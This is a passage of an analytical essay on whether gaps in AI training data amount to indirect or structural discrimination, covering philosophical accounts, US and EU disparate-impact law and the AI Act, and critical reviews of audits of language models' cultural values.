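Moreau, a professor of law and philosophy at New York University, thinks those who discriminate indirectly are often as much to blame as those who discriminate directly. In her view, both are usually guilty of a kind of negligence. They fail to take some people's interests as seriously as they should, and then fail to act as someone who took them seriously would have.

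She describes employers who keep using a test that minority candidates find harder, even though an equally good and fairer one exists. One employer knows about the alternative and doesn't bother to change. Another suspects that it exists and avoids finding out. A third has never wondered how minority candidates do, because it rarely thinks of them as people who might deserve promotion. She considers all three culpable, though none of them has to dislike anyone. Some of the tests assume experiences that are more common in white families, much as a quality filter for training data can assume a style of writing.

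Moreau's critics deny that people have a duty to consider the interests of disadvantaged groups, in which case neglecting those interests isn't negligence. She answers that these groups' history of exclusion and subordination could well create a special duty, but she doesn't fully defend this claim.

She also argues that blameless ignorance is rare, because those who run large organisations have the information they need or can easily get it. This is less convincing for AI developers. An employer knows that women exist, but a developer could have never heard of most of the world's languages, let alone know the order of events at a Meitei wedding. Still, developers do know that the web leaves out many cultures, and they can check for gaps without knowing in advance which ones they will find.

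In her later work, Moreau describes structural accommodations, arrangements that seem neutral but fit the needs of the dominant group and make other people seem abnormal or invisible. Her example is public toilets divided into men's and women's, which suit most people but make no provision for anyone who is neither. A chatbot that handles an American wedding easily but needs three rounds of correction for a Meitei one fits this description. On her account, such arrangements help to rank groups in a society, so their importance depends on what else the disadvantaged group faces.

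### Lippert-Rasmussen's doubts

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* (2014), Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that indirect discrimination exists but gives three reasons for doubting that it is unjust in itself.

A group can be disadvantaged in one area and still do well overall. He imagines a language test that keeps immigrants out of humanities courses, so they study law, medicine and engineering instead and end up better off than everyone else. He doesn't think this result is unjust to them, even though the test disadvantages them in the humanities. By the same reasoning, Finnish speakers who get clumsy answers in Finnish from an AI system may have little to complain about if their lives are otherwise comfortable.

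Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose a rule changes the benefits that men receive as follows:

| | Best-off 5% of men | Other 95% of men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 490 | 90 | 110 |
| After the rule | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average falls, so the rule seems to disadvantage men, although 95% of them gain. A change to a training corpus could affect a minority culture in the same way if, for example, it replaced a large collection by a few professional writers with everyday text that serves most members better.

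His third reason adapts a familiar objection to strict equality. If one ethnic group has 150 units of whatever matters and another has 120 with indirect discrimination, but everyone has 100 without it, then ending the discrimination makes both groups worse off, and it is hard to see how that is better. Similarly, a developer could close the gap between English and Meitei answers by making the English ones worse, but this wouldn't help any Meitei speakers.

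These are good reasons not to treat every gap as an injustice, but they don't show that real omissions are harmless. Adding text could repair many omissions and help the people affected without making anyone else's answers noticeably worse. Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that the levelling-down objection isn't decisive. In a later paper, *Why 'Indirect Discrimination' Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept*, he accepts indirect discrimination as a legal concept but denies that it is a distinct kind of moral wrong.

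### Discrimination by many hands

Indirect discrimination, as in the height rule, has an agent who adopts or applies a rule, but structural injustice may have no such agent. Mantouvalou and Wolff explain in *Structural Injustice and the Law* that Iris Marion Young distinguished individual wrongs and deliberate state repression from large-scale injustice that results from a society's normal functioning. Her account of cultural imperialism describes such a pattern, in which one group's norms become everyone's standard.

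Haslanger (2022) adds in *Systemic and Structural Injustice* that a social structure can be bad in itself, or bad only because of how it interacts with other structures. An English-only filter would do little damage if every culture had plenty of text in English. It does more damage when mobile data is expensive, schools teach only in a national language, and the crawler follows popular links.

Moreau begins to develop an account of such patterns in *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA. She starts from the work of the United Nations committee on discrimination against women, which looks for "a persistent pattern of acts which do not result from a random occurrence" and accepts that such a pattern can arise with or without a discriminatory purpose. Moreau adds that the pattern runs through many areas of life, that its parts reinforce one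 another, and that it tends to outlast the laws that began it.

Moreau gives the example of Indigenous women in Canada. Child welfare agencies once openly treated them as unfit mothers. The official policy has changed, but local programmes are underfunded and officials often misunderstand Indigenous ways of life, so a disproportionate number of Indigenous children still end up far from their communities. Eidelson uses lack of funding to show that the wide reading goes too far, but here it is one cause of a pattern that Moreau regards as plainly discriminatory. Her example is more persuasive than the school budget because the same institutions had earlier deliberately harmed the same people.

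Moreau attributes the persistence of such patterns partly to stereotypes that recur across institutions, the habit of blaming isolated individuals, and the public's failure to see inaction as a cause. AI development has some comparable mechanisms. Developers reuse one another's tokenisers, filters modelled on chatbot conversations select later models' training data by how closely it matches the style of earlier models, and standard tests rarely reveal what is missing.

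Missing text alone would probably not amount to systemic discrimination on Moreau's account, because the patterns she describes extend across a whole society. It could become part of such a pattern if schools, employers and public offices all relied on models with the same gaps, particularly if the people affected already fared badly in those institutions.

When many people contribute to a pattern, it is also hard to say who has done wrong. Estlund raises this question about Moreau's earlier book in *Moreau on Discrimination and Wrong*. If each engineer's choice removes a small part of a culture's text, each can truthfully say that the result would have been much the same without them. Some philosophers conclude that governments and other major institutions bear the main responsibility for such patterns. A large AI company might well be one of the institutions that bear this responsibility,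 even if its individual engineers do not.

### Three verdicts on five hard cases

Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, notes that the idea of structural injustice has always raised questions about how injustice, wrongness and individual blame are connected. It helps to decide separately whether an omission from training data is discrimination, whether it is wrong, and who is to blame. If a fire service needs tall recruits, for example, its height rule disadvantages women for a good reason, and one could call the rule justified discrimination without blaming anybody.

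A text crawler can't collect text in a language that nobody writes. On the explanatory reading, speaking an unwritten language still explains why its speakers get no service, so this could be discrimination in the neutral sense. It is hard to call it a wrong by the developer, because recording and transcribing a language takes years of work and the speakers' consent, and Cossette-Lefebvre would class an unavoidable disadvantage as a misfortune. But if a government makes a chatbot the only way to apply for a pension, the government is to blame, because the speakers lose something important through a choice it could easily have made differently.

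The word list used to filter C4, which removed African American English at the highest rate, comes closest to satisfying all five premises. The list was a definite rule, it affected a group with a long history of injustice, and other filters were available. The disadvantage is the least certain premise, since some of the deleted text may have been spam or imitation that no speaker of the dialect would miss. If the deletions did make models worse for these speakers, this was indirect discrimination, and probably wrong because a better list would have taken little effort to make. The list's first users may not have foreseen the effect, but developers who kept using it after Dodge and colleagues published their findings in 2021 have less of an excuse.

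When a developer learns of a gap in its training data and leaves it, the effect on users stays the same, so on the explanatory reading the gap was discrimination both before and after. On the motivational reading, leaving it doesn't automatically become discrimination, because someone can know about an effect without acting for the sake of it. The main change is that the developer is more to blame, like Moreau's employer who knows of a better test and can't be bothered to adopt it. A small non-profit that can't afford the repair is less to blame than a large company that could easily pay for it. If the company leaves the gap because it thinks the affected users don't matter much, even Eidelson could call that discrimination.

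If a chatbot can't describe a ceremony because a community keeps that knowledge to itself, the omission respects the community's decision. A developer who took the material anyway would wrong the community, even if the community got better answers as a result. Philosophers who discuss paternalistic discrimination point out that imposing a benefit on people can set back their interest in deciding for themselves. But a community that refuses to share a ceremony has not consented to bad service in everything else. A member can still object if the chatbot misunderstands her language or invents a ceremony to fill the gap. Some members may also disagree with whoever made the decision, and others may have refused only because outsiders misused their knowledge in the past.

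A model that writes "color" for a British reader is biased towards American usage and slightly inconveniences the reader because of their variety of English. This is trivial discrimination if any trait can be the basis for discrimination, but it isn't discrimination at all if the trait has to mark a disadvantaged group. Cossette-Lefebvre discusses a similar example of Lippert-Rasmussen's, a ban on fox hunting, which imposes a local disadvantage on the British upper class without wronging it. The model's spelling seems best described as bias without discrimination. That description would fit poorly if software marked down Nigerian job applicants for British spellings, since they could lose work and might already face other barriers.

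### What a sceptic can accept

Someone who thinks discrimination requires a thought about the group can still object to these omissions. Eidelson, who holds this view, raises a similar objection about predictive algorithms. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he argues that inequality is especially harmful when it follows lines such as race or gender. Such inequality encourages self-confirming stereotypes and concentrates hardship among people who depend on one another. Selecting people accurately can make the pattern worse, because those who had fewer opportunities in the past will often look like worse candidates now.

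This objection doesn't require that anyone has wronged a particular person. It also doesn't depend on history, a point on which Eidelson disagrees with Hellman. He thinks the reasons for changing the pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. A sceptic can therefore reject the argument's second and fourth premises and still want developers to repair their data. She can also support laws against indirect discrimination because of the good they do.

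Her reasons lead to somewhat different priorities and apply only if the repair would reduce the inequality. In Eidelson's example, a bank relaxes its lending rules to help Black applicants, but many of them default and end up worse off. Adding thousands of pages of imitation AAL to a corpus could fail similarly. A sceptic would also repair the models that screen job applicants well before the ones that plan weddings, because jobs do more to shape the pattern. On this view, the Meitei bride with the muddled schedule could fairly complain that the product is bad, but not that its makers had discriminated against her.

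## Discrimination without intent in law

Courts in the United States and Europe can find discrimination without proof that anyone intended it, so a claimant doesn't have to settle the philosophers' dispute about motives. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination. The rules differ in detail, but a case usually goes through four steps:

1. **A neutral practice.** The claimant identifies a rule or practice that applies to everyone.
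2. **A disproportionate effect.** The claimant shows that it disadvantages a group the law protects.
3. **A justification.** The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
4. **A less harmful alternative.** The practice is still unlawful if another one would meet the need equally well and do less harm.

In American employment law, the claimant has to prove the fourth step. In European Union law, it is part of the defendant's justification, because a practice that does avoidable harm isn't necessary.

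### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. It had employed them only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. From 1955 the company required a high school diploma for jobs in the other departments. It added two aptitude tests on 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, took effect. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school.

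The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees in 1971, as Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* recounts. It held that good intentions don't excuse hiring procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and have nothing to do with ability. White employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily. The Court also noted that Black people in the state had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, so the diploma rule extended the effects of that injustice to hiring.

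In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the second step. They divide the group's success rate by the most successful group's rate, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disproportionate effect. For the diploma rule, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.34, or about 0.35. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

### Two European cases about Roma

*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* concerned 18 Roma children from Ostrava. Head teachers had placed them in special schools for children with learning disabilities, based on psychological tests and with their parents' consent. About 50% of Roma pupils in Ostrava attended these schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils.

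The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, ruled for the children in 2007 by 13 votes to 4. It held that reliable statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the government then has to rebut. The government couldn't do so, partly because the tests had been designed for the majority population and might have misjudged Roma children. The parents had signed their consent, but the Court doubted that they had been told enough for it to be informed. The tests closely resemble a model trained on the majority's text, because both apply one group's norms to everyone.

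The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that "would put persons of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage". A practice is exempt if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district on pylons six or seven metres up to prevent tampering. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district, complained that she couldn't read her meter. She wasn't Roma, but the Court held that the directive also protects people outside the targeted group who suffer the same disadvantage.

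The Court left the Bulgarian judges to decide whether the company had acted because of residents' ethnicity, which would make the discrimination direct. If it hadn't, preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the Court thought the high meters were probably disproportionate because they stigmatised a whole district, including residents who had never tampered with anything. It also held that a "particular disadvantage" doesn't have to be serious.

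### The American retreat since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, closed all its pending disparate-impact charges that September. De Kervor and Levine, two lawyers who oppose the order, write that the agency also removed its 2023 AI guidance from its website.

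The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out a legal argument for the policy in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race so that their numbers don't expose them to lawsuits. The opinion's main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done best. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was itself racial discrimination.

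The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Duke Power would have had a much better chance of winning its case under these rules. They would also bring American employment law close to the view that discrimination requires having the group in mind.

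The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and the 1991 statute remains in force. Workers can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC. The position in other areas varies:

- **Housing.** The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact rules. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*, a law firm's summary from later that year, describes the proposal as still pending. Even if the department adopts it, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognising such claims under the Fair Housing Act will stand.
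- **Credit.** A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from federal credit regulations, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute itself covers unintended effects.
- **Federally funded services.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies such as schools and hospitals that receive federal money. Since 2001, only agencies have been able to enforce its rules on effects. The Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department did the same in a rule discussed in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

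The retreat therefore matters most in federally funded services, where individuals can't take over the enforcement that agencies have abandoned.

Some states have moved the other way. New York wrote disparate impact into its employment law in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025). New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules the same month for housing, lending, employment, contracting and places open to the public. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) notes that they come with guidance on AI. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new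 disparate-impact rule*.

In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents say a race-neutral admissions policy targets Asian American children. The question is whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove *intentional* discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The case doesn't directly test liability for unintended effects, but the ruling could influence how courts treat it.

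### The four steps applied to a language model

Suppose a company in New Jersey ranks written job applications with a language model trained on very little African American Language (AAL). Ranking everyone with the same model is the neutral practice. A rejected Black applicant would compare the success rates of Black and white applicants. She would only need to show that the ranking caused the gap, not that the missing text did. Researchers have yet to establish that second link firmly, even for open models.

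The company could reply that the job requires standard written English. That defense is plausible for a copy editor and much less so for a warehouse worker. If the defense succeeded, the applicant could still propose an alternative, such as a model that scores experience and ignores prose style. She would need evidence that it worked equally well and that the company had refused to adopt it.

American courts normally require the claimant to identify the particular practice that caused the harm. Showing that an employer has few Black employees isn't enough, since that could have many causes. But if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice. This could help claimants who can't inspect a model's training data.

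A claim against the model's developer would be harder. An applicant who challenged a quality filter would have to trace her rejection back through post-training and pretraining to the text the filter removed. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, even the claim against the employer would probably fail, because using a model to sort thousands of applications has an obvious business purpose.

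### Whether the law protects language or culture

Title VII protects race and national origin, among other traits, but doesn't list language or culture. The EEOC has long treated the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group as part of national origin. In a comment on the federal housing proposal, the California Civil Rights Department (2026) likewise says that disparate-impact claims can challenge English-only policies in housing. By contrast, the federal housing department threatened in September 2025 to cut off state agencies that kept enforcing certain protections, including those for language, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*.

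Culture has less legal protection than race. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a Black woman who had lost a job offer because she wouldn't cut off her dreadlocks. It held that Title VII protects traits people can't change but not cultural practices associated with a race. The case concerned intentional discrimination, so it doesn't rule out a claim based on effects.

Using race as a substitute for dialect can also hide the harm. Suppose a quarter of Black applicants write in AAL and 20% of them pass the screening, while 50% of all other applicants do. The pass rate for Black applicants as a whole is then

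0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 50% = 42.5%

Dividing by 50% gives 0.85, which is above the 0.8 threshold, even though AAL writers pass at 0.4 times the rate of everyone else.

The EU directive covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice described ethnicity as based on things such as shared language, religion and cultural traditions, which can cover many minority cultures. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it held that country of birth alone isn't enough to establish ethnic origin. A system that worked badly for immigrants in general might therefore be harder to challenge than one that worked badly for Roma. The European Convention lists language and association with a national minority as protected grounds, but claims under it are brought against states, so it affects companies only indirectly.

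### Which answers count, and who is liable

The EU directive covers employment, education, social protection and services available to the public. A public chatbot probably falls within the last category. Even repeated bad advice about weddings might count as a disadvantage, because the disadvantage needn't be serious. No US federal law generally prohibits unintended discriminatory effects in consumer software. A claim there is much more realistic when a model helps decide who gets a job or a home.

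Several firms may have contributed to that decision. One collected the web pages, another trained the model, a third built a hiring product with it, and an employer bought the product. The employer is the obvious defendant, but it may not be the only one. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black man over 40 with a disability says that Workday's screening software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the software discriminates. It gives plaintiffs little help against a firm that only supplied text.

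### Proving the effect

Small minorities have a statistical problem. Suppose half of all applicants pass a screening, but only 6 of 20 Meitei applicants do. By chance alone, one would expect 10 to pass, with a standard deviation of

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2

The result is about 1.8 standard deviations below expectation, and American courts often look for a gap of at least two or three. If 60 of 200 applicants had passed, the pass rate would be the same, but the gap would be 5.7 standard deviations. Members of a small culture can therefore face the same disadvantage as members of a larger one and be unable to prove it.

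Applicants also rarely know how others fared. This could get worse in the United States, where the EEOC has voted to propose ending the reports in which employers disclose their workers' demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. European employers often hold no data on ethnicity. The directive's wording helps because it is enough that a practice *would* put a group at a disadvantage. A claimant could try to show this with a controlled test, such as submitting matched applications in two dialects.

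### Complaints about language and automated decisions

No court appears to have ruled on a claim that a language model disadvantaged people because its training data omitted their culture. The closest complaints concern other systems.

In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a lender whose statistical scoring system used applicants' sex, age, place of residence and mother tongue. The lender had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have received it if his mother tongue had been Swedish, a minority language in Finland. Because the system used language openly, this was direct discrimination and much easier to prove than a case about text missing from training data.

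The American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado in March 2025 on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman. The software company Intuit had denied her a promotion after an automated video interview run by HireVue. The complaint alleges that speech recognition works worse for deaf people and for speakers of varieties such as Native American English. HireVue says that the complaint has no merit and that Intuit didn't use HireVue's AI assessment.

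### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Discrimination law usually applies after someone has suffered a disadvantage. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates training data before any harm occurs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and access to public benefits, but not a general chatbot that plans weddings.

Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. The provider must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data that prevent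 compliance. The Act allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct these biases under strict conditions.

A hiring tool for Bulgaria would therefore need data suited to Bulgarian applicants, probably including Roma, but its provider could leave out the Meitei. "Sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold, and a national average could again hide a minority. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model may be unable to see the pretraining corpus, and it is unclear how far the company must examine it. Testing the finished tool on applications from the relevant groups would be more practical.

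The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

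## What audits of model values show

In a value audit, researchers give a model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of real populations. Courts want evidence of who lost a job or a loan, which is much harder to collect.

### How a value audit works

Audits most often compare a model's answers with results from the World Values Survey, which has covered representative samples of people in more than 90 countries since 1981. Researchers ask the model some of the survey's questions, usually many times each, put its answers on the same scale as the national results, and measure the distance between them.

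*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. A model that always answers 7 would be 4.2 points from the Chinese average and 0.3 from the American one. Dividing by 9, the largest possible gap on this scale, gives distances of 0.47 and 0.03, so the model would appear to match the American average almost exactly on this question.

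But 39% of the Americans in the survey answered 10, which this model never does. Many audits therefore compare the whole spread of answers. They often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other:

W = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of answers at k or below, and the sum runs from k = 1 to k = 9. If half of a population answers 1, the other half answers 10 and the model always answers 5, the averages are only half a point apart. But F differs by 0.5 at every k, so W is 4.5 / 9, or 0.5. In the real data, 37% of American men aged 30–49 with a medium level of education answered 10. Bielik, a Polish model asked to answer as such a man, chose 5 in 90% of its runs, and W was 0.365.

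### OpenAI's older models on a map of values

The best-known audit, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), compared OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o with 107 countries and territories. It is now mainly of historical interest because those models are old.

The researchers used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists built from ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, national pride, God and abortion. The map combines the answers into two scores. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and protecting the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A model's distance from a country is the length of a straight line between them:

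d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Tao and colleagues told each of five models to answer as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they also tried nine variations of that description and averaged the results. All five models gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's values and furthest from those of Jordan, Libya and Ghana.

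The team then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to the survey for 71% of countries, but it made some good matches much worse:

| Country or territory | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
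| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's answers resembled those of Finns when the prompt didn't mention Finland, but not when the prompt asked for Finnish answers. The default resemblance was therefore not evidence that the model could accurately reproduce Finns' views.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean could come from the training text, the English prompts or the values of OpenAI's staff, but their study design can't separate these causes. The map's two scores capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two populations can have the same position on the map and still disagree about a lot.

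### Advice on ten personal dilemmas

A model's survey answers may not reliably predict how it responds when someone asks for help. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice models give by presenting Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to leave her job. In another, an eldest child with ageing parents has a career opportunity abroad.

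The audit tested three models on ten dilemmas for each of ten countries. For nine of the countries, each dilemma had three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. This produced 840 replies, 810 for the nine countries and 30 for the United States, in nine languages (seven according to the abstract).

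Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, each scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Collectivist advice gives more weight to family, community and authority, while individualist advice gives more weight to the person's own wishes. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a national score on the same scale, derived from the World Values Survey. A positive gap is supposed to mean the advice was more individualist than the country.

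The average gap was +0.76. These four countries show the range, with the advice and national scores averaged from the study's detailed figures:

| Country | Advice | National score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.43 |

The gap was largest (+1.85) on the topic of a woman whose husband wants her to stay at home. It was negative (−0.26) on the topic of an employee who wants to challenge a manager, because the models advised caution.

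The gaps are unreliable, however, because most of the national scores come from the wrong survey questions. The table compares the audit's labels with the questionnaire of the World Values Survey:

| Dilemmas | Label in the audit | Actual survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
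| Degree chosen by parents, manager, doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Eldest child, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Therapy, religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion |

Only the last label is right. Confidence in universities does not measure whether Indians think married women should work. The survey has better questions for some of the dilemmas, including one on whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents.

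Several national scores are also exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Under the paper's formula, a country could get such a score only if everyone there gave the same extreme answer. Jeripity Venkata probably stretched the scale to fit the range of national averages, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

The reversal for Japan means little because Nigerian and Japanese users received almost the same advice (3.9 and 3.7), and nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from the national scores. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models relied on an outdated stereotype of Japan, but the data can't support that. The Nigerian gap is also flawed because the study used English as Nigeria's local language, so a third of the "Nigerian" prompts were in English, named no country and were identical to the American ones.

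The scores for the advice itself, which don't depend on the survey, are more informative. They averaged well above the midpoint of 3 for nine countries and about 3.0 for India. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the English prompts lowered the score from 4.2 to 3.8. The models seem to have leaned towards individualist advice and adjusted it somewhat for the user's country.

Even this depends on the AI judges, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Both judges also knew the user's country, which may have affected what they considered individualist. Human raters would be a useful check. *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* used them in 1,718 sessions to rate the replies of five models.

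### Does a model's origin predict its bias?

In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether a Chinese model represents Chinese people best. They compared three open models: Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Poland wasn't in the latest wave of the survey, so they used Slovakia instead.

They described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and had each model answer the question about God 100 times as each of them. Because the prompts named the country, this tests how well a model imitates a population, which is different from the values it expresses by default. The table gives the average Wasserstein distances, where lower is better:

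| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home population, and Qwen did worst on China. It mostly answered 7 or 8 even when answering as a Chinese respondent, although 52% of the Chinese people in the survey answered 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that raters in post-training preferred replies respectful of religion, but they didn't test this.

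They attribute the other models' good scores on China to the distribution of the answers, since answers bunched at one end of a scale are easier to match than answers spread across it. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model first has to pick the right end, which Bielik did and Qwen didn't.

Gemma's score of 0.199 for China is doubtful. According to the paper, Gemma answered 7 for almost every kind of person, but a constant 7 would be at least 0.47 from the Chinese answers, as in the worked example. Either the paper's description or the score must be wrong.

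The comparison is too small to rule out an effect of origin. It rests on one question, and Qwen has about a third as many parameters as the other two models, which could explain its poor imitation. But other evidence also suggests that origin matters less than other factors. Wang and Suresh found that the language of a prompt mattered more than the developer's country. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation by Chinese and American models, cites research in which models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by nationality. A government that buys a locally built model can't assume it will reflect local values.

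### Answers that change with the format

All these audits assume that a model has fairly stable values to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One audit used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but each often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering the options could therefore make a model's answers seem to match a different country's.

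In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters greatly changed their preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook (an effect of 0.77), but barely changed their preference between letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy (an effect of 0.015).

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. With prompts that a program had optimised for the task, they still differed almost twice as much. This seems to contradict the improvement that Tao and colleagues found for most countries. A likely reason is that the cultural map condenses ten answers into two scores,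 which lets some errors cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question.

Earlier work had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking of countries when GPT-4o had to favour one side. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared.

This means that an audit with forced choices can't show how a model would answer if it were free to stay neutral. The ranking could still matter, because an employer with one vacancy has to choose between candidates, and a lean that appears only in forced choices could affect who gets the job. Khan and colleagues stop short of calling such audits fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to find where their own results fail.

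### Designs that answer the criticism

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) aims to build an audit whose results remain stable under such changes. It reviews 14 earlier tests of model values, only three of which reported any measure of reliability. Its own test gives 20 models everyday scenarios with two legitimate options, one for each end of a scale on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model's score is the share of its answers at one end.

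The team varied the role the model played and the topic. For 11 of the models, they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the temperature. The scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The test can therefore support a claim that one model gives more secular answers than another. It can't show how far either model is from a population such as Jordan's, because that distance depends on the scores themselves.

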